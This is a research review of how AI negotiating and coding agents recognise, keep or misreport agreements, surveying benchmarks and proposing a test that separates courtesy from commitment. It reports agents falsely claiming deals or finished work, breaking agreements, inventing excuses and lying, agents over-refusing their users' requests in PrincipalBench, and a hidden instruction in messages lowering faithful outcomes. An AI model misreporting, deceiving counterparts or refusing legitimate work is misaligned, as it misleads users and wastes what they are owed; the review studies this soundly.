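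Pan and colleagues also removed the consent step in tests with some of the models and games. User-facing errors fell from 13.4% to 4.3%, plausibly because the agent no longer had to describe the deal at the end. The lower error rate is a poor reason to drop consent, because users would then be unable to refuse a deal. In another version, the user could read the messages between the agents. This didn't reduce the error rate (13.9%) or get users better deals.

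Letting users check the facts may work better when they are already involved in the task. Advani studied three kinds of customer service. In airlines and retail, only the agent could see and change the records, and false claims of success made up 45% and 47% of failures. In telecoms, the simulated customer could also check the facts, and false claims of success made up 3% of failures. Customers could check in only one of the three settings, so we can't be sure that checking made the difference. The bicycle seller is also in a weaker position than the telecoms customer, because she can't check for herself whether the buyer has decided.

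People may be less careful than a model that reads everything on the screen. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests to take actions such as sending a file. Half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set. Volunteers who saw a short description approved 55.0% of these unsafe requests. Those who saw the original restriction and a full log of events approved 32.5%, but typically took 39 seconds over each decision instead of 16. A third display used the same facts to spell out what the action would lead to. Volunteers who saw it approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests, although its advantage over the log could be due to chance.

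People who see many such requests may also stop reading them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both consider this approval fatigue a core weakness of asking users to confirm each action.

The simulated users in PRESENT may not decide as real ones would. Pan and colleagues tried three models as the user in two of the games, and the rate of misreporting stayed between 11.7% and 15.5%, so that result doesn't depend much on which model plays the user. But it doesn't show whether a person would consent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compares 31 simulated users with 451 people, finds that the simulated ones are more cooperative and push back less often when something goes wrong. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's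 success rate can vary by up to nine percentage points depending on which model plays the user. In the camping game, the second user decided in its private reasoning to consent but then submitted a refusal, so the refusal that exposed the false "DEAL CONFIRMED" may have been an accident.

A better request for consent would take its facts from the record instead of the agent. In the $43 deal, it could have shown the user the instruction to offer $42 first, next to a log with no such offer. But the user's consent doesn't show that the other side has agreed, so in PRESENT the software asks for it only after the other side has formally proposed the same terms. Without that check, a seller could approve a sale at $1,000 to a buyer who has agreed to nothing.

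## A resource-sharing game in which models talk first and commit later

In the bargaining games of Pan and colleagues, as in several other negotiation tests, an agent accepted a deal by making a formal move. Outside such tests, agents often agree in ordinary conversation and act later, so either side can say yes and then do something else. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) built a game around this gap between agreeing and acting. Two language models discuss how to share a pool of resources, and then each buys what it wants. The discussion is not binding, and if together they ask for more than the pool contains, neither gets anything.

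The game tests whether agents keep agreements more than whether they recognise them, so it is only indirectly relevant to false agreement. But it shows how much an agent can lose by relying on another agent's yes, even if it has understood that yes correctly.

### How the game works

In one version, the pool holds ten units of wood, ten of stone and six of gold. Each agent has $18 to spend on at most two of the three resources. It also has three private projects that turn resources into points. For example, one project uses one stone and five wood to earn nine points. The agents exchange up to five messages each and can reason privately between messages. Either agent can submit its purchase early, and the other then learns that it has submitted but not what it bought. The pool refills after each round, and a game lasts four rounds.

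The researchers varied how much the agents' interests conflicted, which they measured by dividing the most the two agents could earn together by the sum of what each could earn with the pool to itself. At a ratio of 1.0, both agents can get their best outcome. At 0.5, they can earn only half of that sum, so at least one must accept less than its best.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played in every pairing, including against copies of themselves, for 720 games and 2,880 rounds. The agents asked for more than the pool contained, which Yao and colleagues call an overdraw, in 15.7% of rounds. The rate was 24.7% at the highest level of conflict and 6.9% when the agents' goals were fully compatible. An inability to find a good division probably doesn't explain the overdraws, because every model had solved each scenario alone, in one attempt, when it knew both sides' projects.

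Economists use "cheap talk" to mean talk that binds nobody and doesn't directly change anyone's payoff. To measure how it affected efficiency, Yao and colleagues also ran games between copies of the same model in which the agents couldn't talk. Efficiency here is the points the pair earned as a share of the most they could have earned.

| Ratio (lower means more conflict) | Overdrawn rounds without talk | Overdrawn rounds with talk | Efficiency without talk | Efficiency with talk |
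|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78.2% | 30.5% | 18.0% | 63.2% |
| 0.8 | 67.0% | 18.8% | 29.0% | 75.3% |
| 1.0 | 38.5% | 8.8% | 56.8% | 87.2% |

Agents kept their non-binding promises often enough that talking more than tripled efficiency where interests conflicted most. They also learned from failure, earning points in 83.3% of the rounds that followed an overdraw. In a one-time sale, such as a user selling a bicycle, the agent would have no later round in which to apply what it learned.

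No people played this game, so it can't show whether models keep their word less often than people do. Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025) found in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* that people playing a different game told the truth about their private information roughly 80% of the time before making their choices. But those players were revealing what they wanted, and doing that honestly is easier than keeping a promise after a better option appears.

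### Understanding each other and agreeing

Yao and colleagues describe the agents' difficulties as failures of grounding, the process by which speakers establish that they understand each other well enough for their current purpose. People do this by repeating a number back, asking what the other person meant, or correcting a misunderstanding. *Dialogue is the Plan* (İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) gives an example in which one agent writes "Schedule it for 2 PM" and another answers "Confirmed". The agents are in different time zones and neither has mentioned it, so they will turn up at different times.

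Grounding differs from agreement. An acknowledgement such as "Got it, $1,000, thanks" helps to ground the price without accepting it, and two agents can sincerely say yes to each other without having grounded what they were agreeing to, like the pair scheduling the meeting. İnan and colleagues recommend that agents keep a shared record and add an item only after one side has presented it and the other has accepted it. This would separate what somebody mentioned from what both sides established. They base the recommendation on older research on dialogue and do not test it.

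Even a well-kept shared record shows only what the two sides agreed to. In the resource game, an agent still has to keep its purchases within that agreement.

### Did agents buy what they had agreed to buy?

To find broken agreements, Yao and colleagues searched the last two messages before each of the 452 overdrawn rounds for phrases such as "agreed", "deal" and "sounds good". They found at least one such phrase in 52.3% of the rounds, and they describe those rounds as cases in which the agents agreed on a split and then violated it.

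The search can't support that description. It counts "sounds good" as a commitment, the same mistake a careless agent would make with the bicycle buyer. It also looks for "sure", which would match "I'm not sure", and "agree", which would match "I can't agree to 6 fur", a refusal in one of the study's own transcripts. Another search phrase is "I'll take", which an agent may use to announce its own plan without accepting anyone else's. Successful rounds presumably contain many of the same phrases. The 52.3% is therefore best read as the share of overdrawn rounds in which an agreement might have existed.

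The researchers also had a language model, MiniMax M2.5, read every round and label what went wrong. It produced 2,372 differently worded labels, good and bad, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced to 16. Three of the 16 concern mismatched plans and beliefs. The middle column covers all rounds in which the pair earned less than it could have. A round can have several labels.

| Label | What it describes | Rounds that fell short of the best result | Overdrawn rounds |
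|---|---|---|---|
| Specification dispute | The agents disagree about what a project requires | 31.2% | 43.6% |
| Incomplete coordination | Each agent leaves with a different idea of the plan | 15.3% | 23.7% |
| Agreement abandonment | An agent doesn't buy what it had agreed to buy | 15.3% | 23.2% |

A little under half of all rounds fell short of the best result, so the last label, abandonment, applies to about 7% of all rounds. Agents abandoned agreements in about 5.5% of rounds when their goals were fully compatible and about 8% when their goals conflicted, as one would expect if some agents broke agreements because doing so looked profitable. Yao and colleagues write that abandonment was most common in the fully compatible games, but their figure of 18.7% is a share of only the rounds that fell short, and far fewer rounds fell short in those games.

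These labels are weak evidence. In the preprint, Yao and colleagues warn that they had not checked the judge against human readers and that the rates are only "directional". Their table shows that the judge found abandonment in 23.2% of overdrawn rounds, compared with 52.3% for the word search, so the two methods don't confirm each other. When they compare the methods in the text, they put the judge's figure at about 50%, close to the search's. They may have reversed the calculation, because about half of the rounds labelled as abandonment were overdrawn.

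The study's example of an abandoned agreement is also a poor one, because neither agent had agreed to anything. One agent wrote privately of the previous round, "They lied to me!" It then bluffed, telling its partner that it was leaning towards one resource before buying another. Its partner said only what it was thinking of buying.

The specification disputes may partly result from the researchers using the same names, project_a, project_b and project_c, for each agent's private projects. In the example for this label, one agent insists that project_c needs two stone and the other that it needs five gold. Each is right about its own project, but they argue until the round fails. Agents negotiating the sale of a bicycle could have the same trouble with "the accessories" if the seller means a lock and the buyer means a lock, lights and a pump.

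### A plan that only one side treated as settled

One transcript shows a broken agreement that can be identified without relying on anyone's label. In the third round of a game, an agent suggested taking two stone and eight wood and leaving its partner eight stone and two wood, and asked whether this worked for the partner's projects. The partner, GPT-5 mini, answered "I accept your split", repeated its own quantities and asked the proposer to confirm. It then submitted its purchase without waiting for the answer.

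When it had to decide, the proposer worked out that all ten units of wood would let it run its best project twice, for 18 points instead of nine, so it asked for two stone and ten wood. Together the agents had asked for 12 wood from a pool of ten, so both got nothing.

Yao and colleagues are not quite right to call this "proposer amnesia" on the grounds that the agent's final reasoning contains no reference to its own proposal. In that reasoning, the agent used the conversation to predict how much stone its partner would buy, assuming the partner had taken "around 5-8 stone as discussed". But it overlooked the two wood and did not treat its own offer as a limit on what it could take.

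In another game, Qwen 3.5 Flash proposed taking six of the ten units of stone and leaving four for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet repeated the numbers, wrote "Let's lock this in!" and submitted. Qwen then announced that it would take all ten and invited Sonnet to use "the remaining stone", although none remained. In both games, the agent that kept the agreement had submitted first, so it could no longer respond when the other agent broke it.

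The two agents that kept their word had not misread anything. GPT-5 mini accepted a specific offer that another agent had just made, and Sonnet confirmed the quantities. So even after a clear acceptance, it makes sense for a bicycle seller to keep the second buyer's phone number until the first has paid.

### What full information changed

In another 120 games, all between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, Yao and colleagues showed both agents all of the projects before they started talking. Overdraws fell from 12.3% of rounds to 8.1%, and efficiency rose from 79.6% to 85.3%. The share of rounds with the best possible result did not improve (52.9% before and 50.0% after).

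Specification disputes fell from 53.1% of the rounds that fell short to 5.0%, as expected once each agent could see that project_c referred to two different projects. Abandoned agreements rose from 10.2% to 22.5%, or from about 23 rounds to 54. With fewer disputes, the agents may have reached more agreements that they could then break. Gemini 3.1 Pro also sorted the labels for these games separately, so part of the rise could come from the sorting. But if the rise is even roughly right, learning what the other side wants reduces misunderstandings without making either side more likely to do what it agreed to do.

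Prompt instructions had mixed effects in 20 games between Qwen and Sonnet at the highest level of conflict. Telling agents to share their projects at the start reduced overdraws from 28.7% to 17.5%. Telling them to reason about the other side's goals lowered the share of best possible results from 20.7% to 16.3%, which Yao and colleagues call a collapse. With 80 rounds, that is a difference of three or four rounds, which could easily be chance.

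They suggest a more direct remedy, which they haven't tested, of requiring each agent to restate the agreed split when it submits its purchase. This would probably have helped the agent that overlooked the wood, but it would do less about Qwen, which announced that it was taking more than its share.

### Coding agents that promise work and don't do it

An agent in the resource game can gain by breaking its word, so when it does, it's hard to tell whether it forgot or was being opportunistic. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) studied pairs of agents that had nothing to gain by breaking their word. Each agent had to add one feature to the same piece of software, working on its own copy and sending messages to the other. The researchers then merged the two copies and tested whether both features worked. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the 652 tasks, roughly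 half the rate of a single agent building both features.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 of the failures and assigned each a main cause. In 32% of them, an agent had not done what it promised, or the pair had never made a promise that either could check. One agent wrote that it would add a "bypass check" at lines 100 to 104 of a file, and later reported with a tick that the work was complete, but the check was missing from the merged software. The agent's partner had relied on the promise and couldn't have discovered the problem, because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the code.

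The most common cause, at 42%, was nearly the opposite error, in which one agent clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if that work would not exist. This resembles a missed agreement. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered. These are percentages of 50 failures, so they don't show how often agents break promises, and the researchers had to use a good deal of judgement to categorise the failures.

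Messages helped these agents much less than they helped the agents sharing wood and stone. When Khatua and colleagues removed the messaging tool, the pairs' success rate did not change significantly, although more of their edits conflicted. The agents could use messages to agree on who would edit which lines, but they often failed to settle how the two features should fit together. In the resource game, the agents mainly had to agree on quantities.

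Pairs that avoided collisions wrote more specific messages, mentioning 32.6 line numbers on average, compared with 22.5 for pairs whose edits collided. Specific wording makes a promise easier to check but doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep it. The broken promise of a bypass check, for example, named exact lines. *AECP* (2026), a later proposal for teams of coding agents, therefore compares each agent's finished work with a record of what it committed to do. A bicycle seller can compare a buyer's promise with the buyer's actions only once payment is due.

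### What courtesy signals when a language model writes it

So far, the bicycle buyer has been a person, and her compliments and hesitations are at least some evidence of what she intends. If she also uses an agent, the same words may reflect how the agent's model usually writes.

Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, compared how people and models give feedback. In each scenario, somebody asks for an opinion on a performance, such as a presentation, and the speaker's true opinion is between zero and three hearts. The speaker may want to be informative, kind, or both. The researchers collected free responses from 156 people and from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, and classified the politeness strategies in them. "Positive politeness" builds rapport, for example with compliments. "Negative politeness" avoids imposing on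 the listener, for example by hedging or being indirect, whether or not the opinion is favourable.

People hedged less as their opinion of the performance improved, but the models kept hedging even when the speaker had loved it. The overall difference in strategies was small but statistically reliable. Other language models classified the strategies first, and the researchers then checked the results by hand. In a multiple-choice version, models also sometimes softened their criticism when the instructions called for accuracy over kindness.

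A cue is evidence of intent only if it is more common with one intention than another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all people who reply to the listing will buy the bicycle. If 80% of the eventual buyers and 40% of the others write warmly, a warm reply raises the chance of a sale from 50% to 67%. If the replies come from agents that write warmly for 95% of buyers and 90% of the others, a warm reply raises it only to 51%.

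This suggests that politeness is weaker evidence of intent when a model is polite by default. That is an inference, because Zhao and Hawkins studied opinions about performances, and none of their speakers had to accept or refuse an offer. Some of their results also count against a strong version of it, because the models' replies still conveyed what the speaker thought. The models used more compliments as the rating rose, as people did. When evaluators chose between a reply written for the true rating and one written for a different rating, they chose correctly about 76% of the time for models and 71% for people.

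The inference is therefore better supported for hedging than for praise. If a buyer's agent writes "I believe that could potentially work for us", the hedges may mean nothing, and a seller's agent that treats them as reluctance could miss a real agreement. Zhao and Hawkins raise a similar concern that people may hear a model's hedged praise as more negative than it was meant, but they did not test this.

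The resource game hints that friendly language may not go with keeping one's word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used words such as "fair", "split" and "compromise" in 53% of the rounds it played, more than either other model, and in 75% when interests conflicted most. The judge also labelled 23.7% of Sonnet's rounds that fell short as abandoned agreements, about twice the rate for the other models. Sonnet may have made more agreements in the first place, since it went along with 44% of the specific proposals it received, compared with 32% for Qwen and 21% for GPT-5 mini. The label also applies to the whole round, so it doesn't show which of the two players broke the agreement. In the transcript with the ten stone, Sonnet was the one that kept its word.

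Researchers could test the inference directly by having models write replies for buyers who have privately decided to buy, decided not to, or not decided, and seeing how well readers can tell them apart. For comparison, the same readers would need to see replies from people in those three positions. The models in the politeness study date from 2024, and newer ones may write differently. Many people also use a model to draft their messages, so an agent often won't know whether the warmth in a reply came from the buyer or the model.

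## How negotiation tests decide that a deal exists

Every test of negotiating agents needs a rule for deciding whether the two sides reached a deal. This rule determines whether the test can detect agents that mistake politeness for agreement, though researchers tend to treat it as a minor detail and focus on measuring who got the better price. If the other side accepts by making a formal move, the agent has nothing to misread, so even a perfect score doesn't show that it could handle a reply like "Sounds great, let me get back to you".

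Six tests from 2025 and 2026 use different rules to decide that a deal exists. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the real belongings of 69 of the company's employees. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had agents haggle over cars, electronics and houses. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, released in May 2026, agents book meetings and buy goods for a user. In TERMS-Bench, from *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents bargain over a price with a scripted opponent. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on business-school exercises. PrincipalBench, from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026), tests whether an agent stays loyal to its user while the other side applies pressure.

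| Test | Who is on the other side | What counts as acceptance | Harm to the user that it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Deal, Anthropic | Another Claude agent | Agreement in free conversation, after which the agents draw up the deal and confirm it | Worse prices for people with a weaker model |
| Risky Game, Zhu and colleagues | Another model | GPT-4o's reading of the latest messages | Broken budgets, sales below cost, overpaying, settling early, endless haggling |
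| SocialReasoning-Bench, Microsoft | Gemini 3 Flash | Microsoft's announcement doesn't specify | Value lost to the other side, careless negotiating |
| TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues | A program whose messages GPT-5.2 writes | A formal "accept" | Poor prices, deals beyond the user's limit |
| PieArena, Zhu and colleagues | Another model, or a business student | Matching written terms from both models, or an accept-or-reject step with students | A small share of the gain, deals worse than walking away |
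| PrincipalBench, Li and Shi | A model playing a role | None, because the test doesn't ask whether a deal exists | Leaked secrets, giving in, refusing the user's own requests |

### Acceptance as a formal move

On each turn of TERMS-Bench, an agent offers a price, accepts the other side's last offer or walks away, and adds a message in its own words. Its opponent is a program with a private price limit, a degree of urgency and a temperament. The program first chooses its move and its price, and GPT-5.2 then writes a message to go with them. That message may be warm or threatening, but it can't change the move. The game ends if the program accepts, so the agent never has to work out whether the other side has agreed.

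The program can't make a non-binding offer either, because the agent can immediately accept any price the program names. The agent never faces a friendly opponent that is still undecided in this game. The same is true of the PRESENT games that Pan and colleagues ran and of the negotiations in Liu's test.

Zhang and colleagues report a rate of "false agreement", by which they mean that an agent closed a deal when no price suited both sides, and so went past its own user's limit. In 600 of the 1,800 games that each agent played, the most the buyer could pay was less than the least the seller could take. Twelve of the 13 models never closed a deal in these games, and Qwen3.6-Plus did so once. These agents therefore reliably refused deals that would have hurt their users. The rate doesn't measure whether they could tell that a deal had been made, because the software always told them.

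Tone still affected the results. The researchers compared opponents that followed the same pricing rules but sent different messages, which either hinted at the opponent's temperament or stayed neutral. All 13 models got 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points less of the available gain when the messages carried hints. The researchers think that warm messages led agents to concede too much, and that pressure also disrupted their bargaining. The comparison can't isolate the effect of warmth, because the opponents that hinted at their temperament sent both warm and pressuring messages. The loss also shrank for all 11 models retested with real price histories from Amazon. But if the researchers are right about warmth, a pleasant tone can cost a user money even when it couldn't be mistaken for agreement.

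### Deals that both sides write down

In PieArena, two models exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds. Each then writes out the terms if it judges that they reached a deal, and software checks whether the two versions match.

This method could catch a false agreement. If the seller's agent writes down a sale at $1,000 and the buyer's agent writes down nothing, at least one has misunderstood the conversation. When different models played each other, they closed a deal in 78.9% to 96.5% of games, depending on the model. But these rates don't show how many of the remaining games ended in a mismatch and how many ended with both sides knowingly walking away.

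Zhu and colleagues have published their data, so somebody could look for games in which only one side recorded a deal, then read the last few messages. This is probably the easiest way to get a first estimate of how often agents make the error. The data would need some cleaning, because a faulty form could look like a missing deal. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced valid forms only 68.3% and 61.9% of the time, often because they added commentary to an otherwise correct answer. The estimate might also be too low, because agents with only six rounds have less room to put off a decision than a real bicycle buyer has.

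The conversations in Project Deal were closer to those in a real marketplace. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. The agents then negotiated for a week on Slack, the company's messaging system, without consulting anyone. They used ordinary language and followed no set procedure. In the run that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic doesn't report how often agents misread replies or tried to confirm a deal that the other side hadn't agreed to.

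Some of the published messages would be easy to misread. One employee had asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. When a seller offered it a folding bike for about $75, the agent called the seller a possible "ray of sunshine", described itself wiping away a tear, and then bid $55. It accepted only later, with "$65 it is!" Another agent, arranging for someone to spend a day with a dog, said it was "FINALLY circling back" after a busy spell moving into a new place, but it had invented the move. It had imitated the way people apologise for a slow reply, without having any reason for the delay. An agent that treated such an excuse as evidence of the other side's situation would be relying on false information.

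Excuses may also be less reliable when price is the only issue. Model judges in PieArena found that OpenAI's o4-mini-high lied in 6.4% of games with several issues, but in 46.8% of games about price alone. PieArena suggests that an agent with only a price to discuss resorts to claims that nobody can check, such as a rival quote. Saying that a partner has to approve the purchase would be another such claim.

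The employees in Project Deal met in person to exchange the goods, but this doesn't show that the deals were genuine, because they had joined an experiment in which they would honour whatever their agents arranged. If an agent had mistaken a compliment for an agreement to buy, its user would probably have paid, and nobody would have discovered the mistake.

### When a model decides whether the buyer said yes

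The Risky Game uses GPT-4o to decide whether a deal exists. After each round, the model reads the buyer's and seller's latest messages and answers with one word: acceptance, rejection or continue. An acceptance or rejection ends the negotiation at once, and after an acceptance the software records the latest price as the sale price.

Under its instructions, GPT-4o judges whether the buyer "clearly agrees" and has explicitly accepted the price. This is a sensible standard, but GPT-4o doesn't see the earlier messages. The instructions also define "continue" as wanting to keep negotiating, which poorly describes a buyer who praises the offer and promises to write again. Zhu and colleagues don't report checking GPT-4o's answers against those of human readers.

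Mistakes by GPT-4o, the judge in this game, would make the agents look worse than they were. Suppose the buyer's agent has a budget of $800 and answers an offer of $1,000 with "That's a wonderful price for a bike like this." If GPT-4o classifies this as an acceptance, the game ends before the buyer can clarify, and the results wrongly show that the buyer exceeded its budget. If GPT-4o instead misses a real acceptance, the agents keep negotiating after they have already agreed.

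The published results put a rough limit on how often the first of these errors occurred. In some games the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so a false acceptance would nearly always have counted as a broken budget, but DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini broke their budgets in only about 0.5% and 0.4% of all their games. GPT-4o therefore can't often have mistaken these two models' courtesy for acceptance at prices above their budgets. When the budget was ample, the same mistake would have gone undetected. Qwen2.5-7B apparently broke its budget in 11.8% of games, but nobody knows how many of those purchases were real.

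PrincipalBench shows how much model judges can disagree in doubtful cases. Its judges decide whether an agent harmed its user, for example by revealing a secret or giving in. On 60 conversations that Li and Shi chose because the answer was clear, three judges agreed every time. On borderline conversations involving a small model that they had trained, two of those judges agreed barely more often than chance, with a kappa of .08. The choice of judge changed one of the main results. Training cut the number of harmful conversations from 47.8 to 39.2 out of 108 when GPT-5 mini was the judge, but only from 42.6 to 41.4 when Claude Haiku was, a difference that could easily be chance.

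Polite non-commitment is borderline almost by definition, so perfect agreement on clear cases is little evidence that models judge it reliably. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than agreement with human judgments, since two models can miss the same cases.

In one of Li and Shi's examples, a buyer offers $11,500 for a car, and the seller's agent replies, "$11,500 works. Let me check with the seller." Li and Shi count this as giving in, which is fair, because the buyer now knows that the agent will recommend the price. But a judge would find it hard to decide whether the car had been sold, because the agent accepts the price and then defers to the seller.

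### What poor bargaining costs

The harms these tests measure come mostly from genuine deals on bad terms. Microsoft scores each deal by how much of the available value the agent won for its user. If a buyer would pay up to $1,000 for a bicycle and the seller would accept as little as $800, a deal at $800 scores 1 for the buyer's agent and a deal at $1,000 scores 0. Buyers' agents closed nearly every deal, but the average score was close to 0 for all four models tested.

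A separate score compares each of the agent's steps with what a simple, competent procedure would have done, such as making a counter-offer before accepting. GPT-4.1 did badly on both scores in 95% of its purchases. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were diligent but still got poor deals in roughly 90% of theirs. Telling the agents to fight for the best outcome helped GPT-5.4 most, but raised its score by only 0.12. Agents did better at booking meetings, although GPT-4.1 once accepted a time that clashed with another appointment.

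In TERMS-Bench too, the number of deals is a poor measure of their quality. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the possible deals and won about 52% of the available gain. Claude Opus 4.6 closed slightly fewer and won 69%.

The Risky Game found that buyers with a weak model paid 1% to 2% more than buyers with a strong model when facing a strong seller. Sellers with a weak model did worse, taking in up to 14% less. Some buyers paid more than the list price, typically after telling the seller their budget. Zhu and colleagues also report that agents with large budgets settled early, citing an average discount nearly nine percentage points smaller than that of agents with small budgets. Part of this gap is probably automatic, since an agent with very little money can only buy at a large discount.

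People may not notice such losses. In Project Deal, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 sold a broken folding bike for $65, while one running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Across 44 items that each model sold once, Opus got $3.64 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12. But participants rated the deals about equally fair, with averages of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 was perfectly fair.

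Agents can also harm their users while reaching a deal. Across the 17 models that Liu tested, 48% of agreements involved a breach of duty, such as revealing the user's limit or agreeing to terms that needed the user's approval. When an agent revealed the limit, the scripted opponent offered exactly that amount and refused to move. A careful rule-based agent normally won 70% of the possible gain, but won nothing when it added a sentence stating its limit. Liu notes that current models exploit such disclosures less than the scripted opponent does.

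None of these failures is a false agreement, in which an agent wrongly concludes that the other side has accepted a deal. A user whose agent sells a bicycle for too little has still sold it, but after a false agreement the user still has the bicycle and may have lost another buyer. Settling early is the most similar failure, because an eager agent might both accept an offer too soon and assume too soon that the other side has accepted one. However, these tests measure only mistakes about what the agent itself should accept.

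An agent can bargain well without being good at recognising consent. When GPT-5 bargained over the price of a property with business students at the end of a negotiation course, it took 60.3% of the gain. But the students finished each deal with an explicit accept-or-reject step, so GPT-5 could have done this well even if it was bad at interpreting vague replies.

### A test that separates courtesy from commitment

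None of these tests varies how courteous a reply is separately from whether it commits the buyer. TERMS-Bench comes closest because it sets tone and moves separately, but it then shows the agent the move. Liu's test repeats each situation with seven different tactics by the other side, four of which change only the wording. An invented deadline or company policy had almost no effect on average, while an instruction hidden in the message cut the rate of fully faithful outcomes by 12 percentage points. Because the underlying offers followed the same rules, those differences must have come from the wording or from chance.

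A test of false agreement could use the same approach. It would consist mainly of replies to one offer, here the bicycle at $1,000, covering every combination of tone and level of commitment.

| | The buyer has committed | The buyer hasn't committed |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "Sounds great, I'll take it for $1,000!" | "Sounds great, let me get back to you!" |
| Blunt | "Fine. $1,000. I'll take it." | "Not decided. I'll write if I want it." |

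To know whether a buyer has committed, researchers would have to set each buyer's commitment before anyone wrote a reply. They could pay people to play buyers and assign each one to be either bound by the price or free to leave. Only the bound buyers would lose money if they failed to pay. Each buyer would then write two replies that fit their position, one warm and one blunt. This would give researchers a record of what each buyer meant, which the studies of refusals lacked.

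People don't always write what they mean, so a bound buyer might write a reply that no sensible seller would treat as a yes. A panel of readers should therefore label every reply without knowing the writer's position. The main test would use the replies on which the panel and the writer agree. The rest would form a second test, in which the right response is to ask the buyer to clarify. This second test could be large, since the coders in the furniture study often disagreed about such replies.

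The replies also need to be hard to sort by keyword. If "get back to you" appeared only in uncommitted replies, an agent could pass by looking for that phrase. Some committed replies should therefore include it, as in "I'll take it for $1,000, let me get back to you about a pick-up time." The price, the earlier messages and the delay before the reply should stay the same within each set. Researchers should count soft refusals as uncommitted replies but report them separately, because mistaking a refusal for agreement is a worse error than mistaking indecision for agreement.

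The agent would see only the text. After each reply, it would update its record, write to its user and decide whether to take down the advertisement or turn away a second buyer. Comparing these steps would show whether an error began when the agent read the reply, recorded it, reported it or acted on it. A control group of models with no bicycle to sell could interpret the same replies, to show whether the goal of selling causes some of the mistakes.

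Tests should let agents ask for confirmation but penalize them for doing so. Otherwise, an agent does best by questioning every reply, including "Yes, I'll take it." For example, some buyers could lose patience and leave when an agent questions a plain acceptance.

The test would need roughly 430 independent replies in each group to reliably distinguish a 5% error rate from a 10% one. Researchers could collect these with less effort by adapting TERMS-Bench. They would add "defer" to the program's moves, hide the moves from the agent and have the language model put each one into words. The model might accidentally word a deferral like a promise, so people would still have to check a sample.

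### Why both error rates matter

The results should include both the share of uncommitted replies that lead to a false agreement and the share of committed replies that lead to a missed one. An agent that never treats a reply as a commitment would score a perfect 0% on the first measure but 100% on the second.

Splitting each rate by tone shows what kind of mistake an agent is making. The numbers here are invented.

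| Agent | False agreement, warm replies | False agreement, blunt replies | Missed agreement, warm replies | Missed agreement, blunt replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes warmth for consent | 40% | 5% | 2% | 25% |
| Too eager for any deal | 30% | 30% | 2% | 2% |
| Distrusts courtesy | 2% | 10% | 35% | 5% |
| Never believes a yes | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

With equal numbers of each kind of reply, the agent that mistakes warmth for agreement is wrong 18% of the time and the over-eager agent is wrong 16% of the time. A single accuracy score would make them look similar, even though they need different fixes. The first needs to learn what commits a buyer, while the second needs a stricter standard for declaring a deal, whatever the tone of the reply.

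Li and Shi faced a similar problem with secrets. An agent that refuses every request never leaks anything, so they included tasks in which the user asks for ordinary help and the agent can fail only by refusing. Three of their 13 models harmed their users in more than half of all conversations, mostly by refusing too much. A prompt that told agents to treat the other side as an untrustworthy stranger raised GPT-5 mini's harm rate from 44% to 76% in a single run. Training smaller models mostly reduced leaks but increased refusals, or the reverse. An instruction such as "don't trust friendly replies" could easily reduce false agreements but make agents miss real ones, and a test that counted only false agreements would record this as an improvement.

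Users can also use the two rates to estimate how many announced sales would be false in their own market, where real acceptances may be much rarer than in the test. Suppose an agent has a false agreement rate of 5% and a missed agreement rate of 10%. In a test with 500 committed and 500 uncommitted replies, it would announce 475 sales, of which 25, or one in 19, would be false. In a marketplace where only 100 of 1,000 replies are real acceptances, the same agent would announce 135 sales, of which 45, or one in three, would be false.

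## When a brief reply binds in law, and systems that require an explicit acceptance

Researchers can decide before a test which replies count as commitments, but when real parties disagree about a reply, a court may have to decide afterwards. It can find that someone made a contract even if they meant only to confirm receipt of a message. This happened to a Canadian farmer who answered a text message with a thumbs-up emoji, and it cost his company more than $82,000. No AI agent was involved, but the case depended on whether the reply was an acknowledgement or an acceptance.

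### A thumbs-up for 87 tonnes of flax

Chris Achter runs a farming company in Saskatchewan. On 26 March 2021, Kent Mickleborough, a buyer for the grain company South West Terminal, texted farmers that he would pay $17 a bushel for flax delivered that autumn. After speaking to Achter by phone, he drew up and signed a contract for 87 tonnes with delivery in November. He texted Achter a photograph of the front page with the message "Please confirm flax contract". Achter replied with only a thumbs-up emoji.

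Achter had not yet sown the flax, and the crop failed. In November he told Mickleborough that he didn't have to deliver, because he had never signed the contract. By the end of that month flax was trading at $41 a bushel, and South West Terminal sued.

Mickleborough swore that he and Achter had agreed on the sale by phone and that Achter had promised to confirm it by text. Achter swore that they had not discussed the details and that his thumbs-up meant only that he had received the contract. He said that he expected the full version to follow by fax or email, and that he would have insisted on a clause releasing him if bad weather ruined the crop.

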